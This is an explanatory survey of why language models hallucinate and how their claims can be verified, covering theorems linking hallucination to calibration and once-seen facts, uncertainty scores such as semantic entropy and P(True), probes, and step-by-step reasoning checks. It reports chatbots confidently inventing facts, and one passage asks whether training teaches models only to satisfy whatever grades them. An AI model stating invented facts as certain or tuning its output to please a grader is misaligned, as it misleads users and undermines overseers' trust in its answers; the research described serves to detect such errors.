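# Verifying what language models claim: explicit reasoning and uncertainty estimation

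## Plausible claims, true claims and what it takes to tell them apart

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they state as fact is false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain and, in genetics, for the PanGenome Graph Builder, software introduced in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024).

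A reader could reject Claude's invention without knowing anything about investment funds, because its initials are wrong. The other two have the right initials, so the reader needs a fact from another source to reject them.

A claim is any statement in a model's output that can be true or false. A claim is plausible if it is likely as text, given the model's training data, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a plausible but false claim that a model states as fact. Verification is any procedure that ends in a verdict on whether a claim is true, and the verifier is the model, program or person that gives the verdict.

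### How text comes to be likely

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which is often a fragment of a word). To write, it picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose the text so far is "PGGB stands for", and the model gives "Perfect" a probability of 0.02, then "Guard" 0.1, "Group" 0.3 and "Buy" 0.2. The probability of the phrase is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.00012, and none of those numbers depends on whether a Perfect Guard Group Buy exists.

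The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to a very large body of text. That text doesn't label statements as true or false, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Truth still influences the probabilities indirectly. For example, people name Paris as the capital of France far more often than Lyon, so the likely continuation is also the true one. More text makes the rules of spelling clearer, but there is no rule for predicting a birthday. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could learn to do, however many photographs it had.

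### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

In their account of pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that models will produce falsehoods even when every training text is true, so bad training data can't be the only cause.

They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts and errors. A model's error rate is the probability that a text sampled from it is an error. They then set a second task, which looks easier: given a text, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in training, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. One looks up the probability that the model gives to the text and answers "valid" if it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, and the theorem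 is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ.

The last two terms are usually small. False statements far outnumber true ones, since each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the texts above the threshold.

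The factor of two comes from comparing how often an error appears in the test with how often the model generates it. Each error has a weight in the test of one half divided by the number of errors. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability of more than 1 divided by that number, so the model generates each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The classifier can also reject a valid text if the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model places as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid text below the threshold can hold very little of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

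A person whose birthday never appears in the training text is a good check on the bound. A model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. The bound is twice that error rate, minus 1/364 for the ratio of valid texts to errors and 0 for δ, which gives 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

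The word "easier" has a limited meaning here because the errors in this test are random. In practice, a verifier faces errors that a model gave enough probability to generate, and those may be much harder to spot. The theorem relates a model's errors to how well its own probabilities separate valid outputs from errors, so it doesn't show whether a different verifier could judge them easily.

### Facts seen only once

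Misclassification rates are hard to measure. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already linked hallucination to a quantity that can be counted in the training data. The 2026 theorem extends their result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know".

The tool is an estimator that Alan Turing devised. It uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100.

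Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once in the set. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday was not in the training set. A calibrated model gives a date for these people as often as the training text does, and the date is right one time in 365. It therefore hallucinates on about 20% of birthday questions.

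In the exact result, the hallucination rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than the once-seen share minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where N is the number of training examples. With δ = 0, this floor is 18% for 100 million examples but under 8% for one million, so "at least 20%" applies only to very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose rate in the 100-million case is at most about 20.1%, so the floor is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve.

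The hallucinations in this result fall on birthdays that were missing from the training text. The birthdays seen once, all of which a model may have memorized, serve to estimate how many are missing. Nothing in training depends on the missing answers, so the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats them as if they were picked at random after training. No method can guess such dates better than chance.

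Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained models that predict each word from the one before it on 10,000 film facts (actor, director, year and so on), and varied how many facts occurred once. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tried.

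The share of facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain every hallucination. Published books and articles are mentioned many times on web pages and in reference lists, so the theorem predicts few errors about them, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between model and task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

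### What the bound assumes, and how a model escapes it

The theorem on once-seen facts assumes error-free training text, facts that follow no pattern, questions that resemble the training data and, most importantly, a calibrated model. Errors in the training text would only make the model do worse.

A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining pushes models towards the weaker form of calibration that the theorem needs. If δ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant would make the model fit the training text better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. It describes the pretrained model as well calibrated and contrasts it with models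 that have gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward some answers over others.

That later stage offers a way out, because a finished product does not have to stay calibrated in this sense. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the formula to this program in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. The program misclassifies nearly every valid text, but δ is close to 1 and cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text does not help by itself, since a calibrated model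 will give that answer about as often as it appears in the text and guess the rest of the time.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that hallucination follows from a simpler property than calibration. Under the original assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can still avoid this by abstaining, provided the phrase "I don't know" is itself in the training data. On this argument, miscalibration helps only when it moves probability back towards statements the model has already seen, which is what Miao and Kearns did by repeating examples. Das and Srivastava also note that truth has no independent meaning in this framework, since a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data might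 produce.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) raises a harder objection to abstention. To abstain at the right moments, a model has to use finite storage to separate the facts it has stored from everything else. The paper assumes perfect data and a closed world in which every statement outside a fixed list counts as false. Even then, a model with limited memory minimizes its average loss by giving the same high confidence to all the listed facts and some unlisted statements. A model that never forgets a listed fact needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, where ε is the share of false statements it accepts. Accepting 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact and accepting 0.1% takes about 10, but no finite amount of memory reduces ε to zero when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Moving the threshold for abstention reduces either false acceptances or needless refusals only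 by increasing the other.

How often models answer wrongly instead of holding back has changed quickly. In the AA-Omniscience test, models answer difficult recall questions without web access and are instructed to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which answered 39% of questions correctly. On a harder revision of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. So models can learn to hold back. A low rate is evidence of restraint, but it can go with knowing very little, as with LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards and has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

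### Kinds of claim

The theorem on once-seen facts is about one kind of claim, but a single sentence can contain several kinds. An example is "The firm, founded in 1987, raised its revenue by 12%, from £50 million to £56 million according to its annual report, and will probably grow again next year."

The founding date is a recalled fact, which can't be derived from the rest of the sentence or by further reasoning. The 12% is a derived result, which anyone can check from the two revenue figures. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) call these arbitrary and systematic facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, and credit the distinction to Kalai and Vempala. The publication year of *The Shining* is an arbitrary fact. An example of a systematic fact is that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which a model can get right without ever having seen the two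 numbers together. Derived results also go wrong for different reasons than recalled facts do. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The two revenue figures are attributed to the annual report, so the claim is true if the report contains them, even if the firm's accountants miscalculated. Anyone with the report can check this by reading it.

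Nobody can mark the forecast true or false today, and many judgments (that a contract is risky, or a proof elegant) never get an agreed verdict. We can still check whether the probabilities attached to forecasts match the outcomes over many cases. Scientific conjectures are in a similar position. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They assume instead that there is a frontier of candidates that the evidence supports but does not settle. If a typical candidate there has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates should produce about one falsehood for every discovery. A model that made only claims the evidence had settled would avoid these falsehoods, but it would also make no discoveries.

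### Measuring confidence and verdicts

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. A verifier then accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the answer key.

| Answer | Model's confidence | In fact | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | right | accepts |
| 2 | 80% | right | accepts |
| 3 | 80% | right | accepts |
| 4 | 80% | right | rejects |
| 5 | 80% | wrong | accepts |
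| 6 | 40% | right | accepts |
| 7 | 40% | right | accepts |
| 8 | 40% | wrong | accepts |
| 9 | 40% | wrong | rejects |
| 10 | 40% | wrong | rejects |

The model is perfectly calibrated because four of the five answers at 80% are right, as are two of the five at 40%. A model that put 60% on every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten are right, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error but hallucinates every time.

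AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right answers and four wrong ones in the table make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Halving every confidence in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

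A model can use its confidence scores to decide when to abstain. If the model withholds every answer with a score below 50%, its errors fall from four to one and its right answers fall from six to four. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because the model scores lower when it abstains.

We need two numbers to evaluate the verifier. Its true positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, five out of six, or 83%. Its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, two out of four, or 50%. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which doesn't show that it accepts half of the wrong answers. A verifier that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 60%.

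### Three approaches

Uncertainty estimation uses signals from the model, without an outside source, to judge whether an answer is likely to be wrong. These signals may be the probabilities of the words, the model's internal states, its stated confidence, or how much its repeated answers vary, which semantic entropy measures by comparing their meanings. In a simple version, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the total, and right ones from 49% to 42%. This method misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, and if Guo and Li are correct, some falsehoods will always be indistinguishable from facts based on signals within the model.

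Checking the reasoning means asking whether each step towards an answer follows. This suits derived results, such as a count of letters in "DEEPSEEK", but helps little with a birthday stated without any reasoning. Checking against outside evidence suits recalled facts and claims about what sources say. In Guo and Li's view, the limit on memory no longer applies once the model can look things up. Kalai and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a search may find nothing conclusive and does not help with a miscount.

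Few people advocate using only one of these approaches, but they disagree about how far each can be relied on. Some expect a model's written reasoning to make a separate measure of uncertainty unnecessary, while others think fluent reasoning can support a wrong answer just as well as a right one. People also disagree about whether checking a claim is generally easier than producing it. This matters because a verifier that finds the work as hard as the original model did will tend to fail on the same problems. It is also unclear whether training makes models reliable verifiers or only teaches them to satisfy whatever grades them. When a person makes the final judgment, the explanation that persuades them may not be the one that helps them catch a mistake.

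## The case for measuring the model's uncertainty

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one when asked again. For example, a model asked several times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". A reader who knows no biochemistry can't tell which answer is right but can see that they differ.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the best-known statement of the case for uncertainty estimation. They argue that many hallucinations are arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers used to choose each word. A model that can only guess at a birthday will rarely give the same date twice, but it will give the same date nearly every time if the birthday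 appears on thousands of web pages.

If most made-up answers are like this, we can find them without looking anything up. A fact-checker needs a source. A detector trained on past hallucinations needs labelled examples, and it may miss errors that don't resemble them. An uncertainty score needs only the model, so it also works on questions that nobody involved can answer. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add that a graded score is more informative than a verdict of "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated".

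### What the score is for

People use uncertainty scores to rank answers by risk, to state a probability of error, and to decide when a model should abstain. A score that works well for one of these uses can be useless for another.

Ranking is the least demanding use of an uncertainty estimate. A reviewer with time to check 50 answers out of 1,000 wants the riskiest 50, so only the order of the estimates matters. AUROC measures how good that order is.

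Most uncertainty scores aren't probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, starts at zero and can exceed one. Kang and colleagues describe two standard ways to convert scores into probabilities. One fits an S-shaped curve that relates scores to the share of right answers, and the other fits a series of steps that can only rise. Both need a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so a user who wants probabilities gives up part of the advantage of working without a reference.

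A model that can abstain needs a cut-off for when to answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention scores zero, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). That is 50% if an error loses one point and 90% if it loses nine. A score that only ranks answers by risk can't be compared with this threshold, but developers can still use it to withhold a fixed share of answers, such as the riskiest 20%. Farquhar and colleagues measure the accuracy of the answers that remain, then summarize it over all possible shares withheld. The survey uses a related measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if the score is no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if it ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one.

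### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability of the whole answer, which follows from the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. People usually add the logarithms of these instead of multiplying them, which gives the same ranking:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token L).

Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so long answers look uncertain merely because they are long. The usual correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens, L. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average. In the earlier example, the four words of "Perfect Guard Group Buy" had probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their logarithms add up to −9.03 and average −2.26, so the perplexity is about 9.6. The model's average uncertainty per word was the same as in a choice among about 9.6 equally likely words. Farquhar and colleagues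 also use this correction, though they note that it has little theoretical support.

A bigger weakness is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each wording has a low probability, although they all mean the same thing. Averaging also gives the word that answers the question no more weight than the words around it. The MARS method gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question, and another method, LARS, trains a small model that takes the tokens and their probabilities together as input.

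### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by comparing meanings. The idea first appeared at a conference in 2023. The standard version, published in *Nature* in 2024, has three steps.

First, the model answers the same question several times, usually ten. It does this at a temperature of 1, a setting at which it picks words according to its own probabilities. (Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words.)

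A second model then groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore belong in the same group. "Paris" and "a city in France" do not, because "Paris" entails "a city in France" but not the reverse.

The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over different meanings:

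SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of group c. If the token probabilities are available, P(c) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling so that all the groups total 1. If they aren't, P(c) is simply the share of the samples that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete variant and found that it works about as well.

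Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different answers give ln 10, or 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some questions came with reference passages, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. Each model gave one answer at low temperature, which counted as its real answer, and ten more to calculate the entropy.

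Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed from token probabilities without the grouping step scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. These figures count every kind of error, including those semantic entropy was not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a large share of these models' errors were arbitrary.

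They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims and marked them true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score was the average entropy of the answers. The researchers used questions because regenerated sentences might cover different topics, such as someone's family one time and their profession the next. The scores ranked the claims better than either of two ways of asking GPT-4 directly, but one of the direct methods was slightly more accurate if the system withheld more than 20% of the claims.

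The method takes more work than its supporters sometimes suggest. Judging one answer requires ten extra answers and a series of entailment tests, which themselves involve judgment. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method gave it a high entropy because the year doesn't entail the day, though few readers would call that uncertainty.

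### The probability of "True"

An older method asks the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed them that answer as a "proposed answer" with the options (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to option A. Unlike verbalized confidence, which the model writes out as a percentage, P(True) is read from inside the model.

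The first results were mixed. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, although the gain was small for long answers such as computer programs. Every model was better at judging answers from smaller models than its own. A model's own errors may be harder for it to spot because they are answers it was already likely to give.

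Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained on human feedback, which looked badly overconfident. They divided its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. This fixed adjustment kept the ranking of answers the same and corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests. They warned that heavier training might damage calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

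### Signals inside the model

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token the model reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the answer from a hidden state. To build one that detects falsehoods, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the hidden states at one layer and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones. SAPLMA, one of the first such probes, works this way. Semantic entropy probes instead predict whether ten samples would have high or low semantic entropy. Once trained, they give an estimate from a single pass through the model, with no sampling.

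In early related work, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would know the answer to a question before writing one. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it, along with an added output, to predict the share of correct answers. The predictor's AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions. It was 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage, neither of which was in its training data. Training on the last-word test as well raised that score to 0.853. A probe may therefore work on tasks far from its training data, but it can't be relied on to do so.

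Hidden states also contain a signal of how much doubt the model is about to express. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They averaged the hidden states for questions that a model answered hesitantly and subtracted the average for questions that it answered assertively. Adding the resulting direction to the model's hidden states during writing produced more hedging, and subtracting it produced less. Expressed doubt was only moderately correlated with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning, and many hallucinations combined high entropy with assertive wording. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions about obscure subjects, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.71, expressed doubt 0.62 and the two together 0.76. On trivia, the combination improved on entropy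 alone by less than 0.01.

Kang and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same questions. The table gives the AUROC of one method from each family. The probe has no result for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to that model's hidden states.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, school maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
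| Weighted token probabilities (MARS) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.815 | – | – |

The probe does best where it is available, as expected of the only one of the four methods that learns from labelled answers. P(True) is the weakest on the small model and the strongest on GPT-4o-mini's maths. On biographies, where one answer contains many claims, all the methods in the survey scored between 0.63 and 0.72.

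### Errors that a model repeats

This approach depends on wrong answers varying more than right ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from their method's scope. They regard misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that training has rewarded as separate problems that need separate treatment. This is a fair way to define a method, but a user who sees a low score doesn't know which kind of error might be behind it. The method's practical value therefore depends on how many errors are of the repeated kind.

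When a model hallucinates, repeated samples of its answer can agree in meaning on nearly all questions, according to *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026). The team, at the bank BNY, tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) on seven datasets, including ambiguous trivia, handwritten cheques and summaries of invented financial news. They generally took ten samples per question. Among the questions with hallucinated answers, all the samples had the same meaning in 39% of cases for the ambiguous trivia and 99% for the financial summaries.

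This limits what any cut-off can achieve. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, so if a share s of the wrong answers have zero entropy, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. For a share of 99% the ceiling is 0.505, which is close to guessing, and for 39% it is 0.805. Standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven datasets. Its best score, on the ambiguous trivia, was still well under the ceiling because the right answers there vary too. For example, a criminal trial may have 6, 7, 12 or 15 jurors, depending on the jurisdiction.

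The 99% probably overstates how often models repeat the same falsehood. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure or one company name can easily end up in the same group. When they used the similarities directly, without grouping, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Its samples must therefore have differed in ways that correlated with error, and the grouping hid those differences. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

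Other counts vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) used a stricter standard, ten identical outputs, and found that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hallucinations on one question set met it. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some datasets nearly half of the answers a model gave consistently were wrong. The two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues missed about a third of GPT-5's errors because both answers agreed. Disagreement between samples is a good reason to check an answer, unless the question has several right ones, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is true.

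Ma and colleagues explain that a language model's probabilities are relative: each one compares a continuation with the others the model might write. If the model has learned only one answer, it gives that answer a high probability even if the answer came from a few poor sources. Low entropy therefore shows that the model has no alternative, either because the answer is well established or because the model has learned no other.

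But ignorance doesn't account for all of these errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model reliably gets right, put them in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They then set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above the threshold, whether they measured certainty by token probability, by the gap between the two most likely tokens or by semantic entropy. Models trained to follow instructions hallucinated with more certainty. In the base version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, about 20% of hallucinations had a probability of 0.5 or higher. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

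The same questions tended to produce these confident errors in two quite different settings, so the errors were not random. For Llama on trivia, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen hallucinations. One setting included deliberate spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing, so the percentages show that such errors exist but don't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

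False information in the prompt has a similar effect. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without a passage, and their token-level uncertainty stayed low. This is a serious problem for systems that look things up before they answer, because a bad search result can make the answer wrong without making the model less certain.

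### What the replies recover

Supporters of uncertainty estimation have several answers to this objection, and each recovers a different part of the loss.

Graded similarity finds differences between answers that grouping hides. The method puts the similarity of every pair of answers into a table and computes the table's von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity s, this is the ordinary entropy of the two numbers (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give 0, while a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.12, where grouping would usually give 0. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, this method raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the cheques from 0.50 to 0.77 and produced the gain on the financial summaries. On the same summaries from GPT-4.1-mini, it did no better than chance. It also cannot detect uncertainty when all the sampled answers are identical.

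Token signals can still help in that case, because a model may give the same answer ten times with a low probability for the decisive word. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds the average uncertainty among the most likely tokens at each position to the variation in average token log-probability across the ten samples. Among single-group answers, TopK was typically higher for hallucinations than for other answers on six of the seven datasets, though the overlap was large. Flagging every single-group answer that scores above the median for answers without hallucinations would wrongly flag half of those sound answers. It would also miss between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

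Ma and colleagues use the raw scores, or logits, that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give two words probabilities of 88% and 12%, as do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues argue that the higher pair suggests more relevant training and that the conversion loses this information, so their score, semantic energy, averages the logits instead. In single-group cases, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50, semantic energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on two models. That is better than guessing but far from reliable, and semantic energy may fail on errors that come from the prompt. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top logit was 31 when a model named the US president from memory and 45 when it repeated a false name from the prompt.

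A model that repeats an error may still disagree with other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) test this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They compare how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the answers of a few other models of about the same size, and use the gap as an extra measure of uncertainty. Where the model's own answers agreed, the gap was larger for wrong answers. Adding it to the usual measure of self-consistency improved ranking and abstention for five models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. Of all the replies, this one addresses the problem most directly, because it uses information that the model doesn't have. For the same reason, it no longer measures only the model's own uncertainty. It also can't detect a misconception that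 all the models picked up from the same web pages.

Li, Dai and Li propose changing the model so that its errors vary more. They trained models on several wordings of each correct answer, which made hallucinated answers diverge in meaning while correct ones mostly kept the same meaning. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary training on single answers raised it to 0.803, so the varied wordings account for about a third of the gain.

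Combining signals helps, but no combination works best in every case. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token signals and meaning groups, and it performed best or tied for best in 11 of 26 pairings of model and dataset. The classifier needs labelled hallucinations from the task, a requirement that uncertainty estimation was meant to avoid.

Probes have the same drawback, but they may detect errors that the other methods can't. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the tokens that the model was least sure of. The probes consistently detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) offers an explanation based on whether rewording a question corrects the error. Some errors disappear under at least one rewording, including those collected by Simhi and colleagues, where the model answers the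 plain question correctly. Other errors persist under every rewording. (The paper calls these "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary.) Comparing the meanings of repeated answers works best on errors that a rewording can correct. Internal signals work best on errors that persist, which are also the hardest to fix, even with outside knowledge.

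## The case for checking the reasoning step by step

An uncertainty score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. With an argument, a reader can check each step, find the one that needs fixing and explain to someone else why it fails. If every step holds, the reader has a reason to believe the answer. People who favour checking the reasoning therefore think arguments are a better basis for trust than scores.

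Reading the reasoning can also expose errors that comparing answers misses. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). The model was asked which city has the headquarters of the multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York City, so a method that compares only answers would detect little inconsistency. But the reasoning behind those three answers identified three different companies: "Smith & Nance", the advertising agency Ogilvy and the broker Smith Barney. At most one of these can be the company in the question.

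The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For that chance to reach 95%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If a checker finds and repairs half of the wrong steps without introducing new errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 78%.

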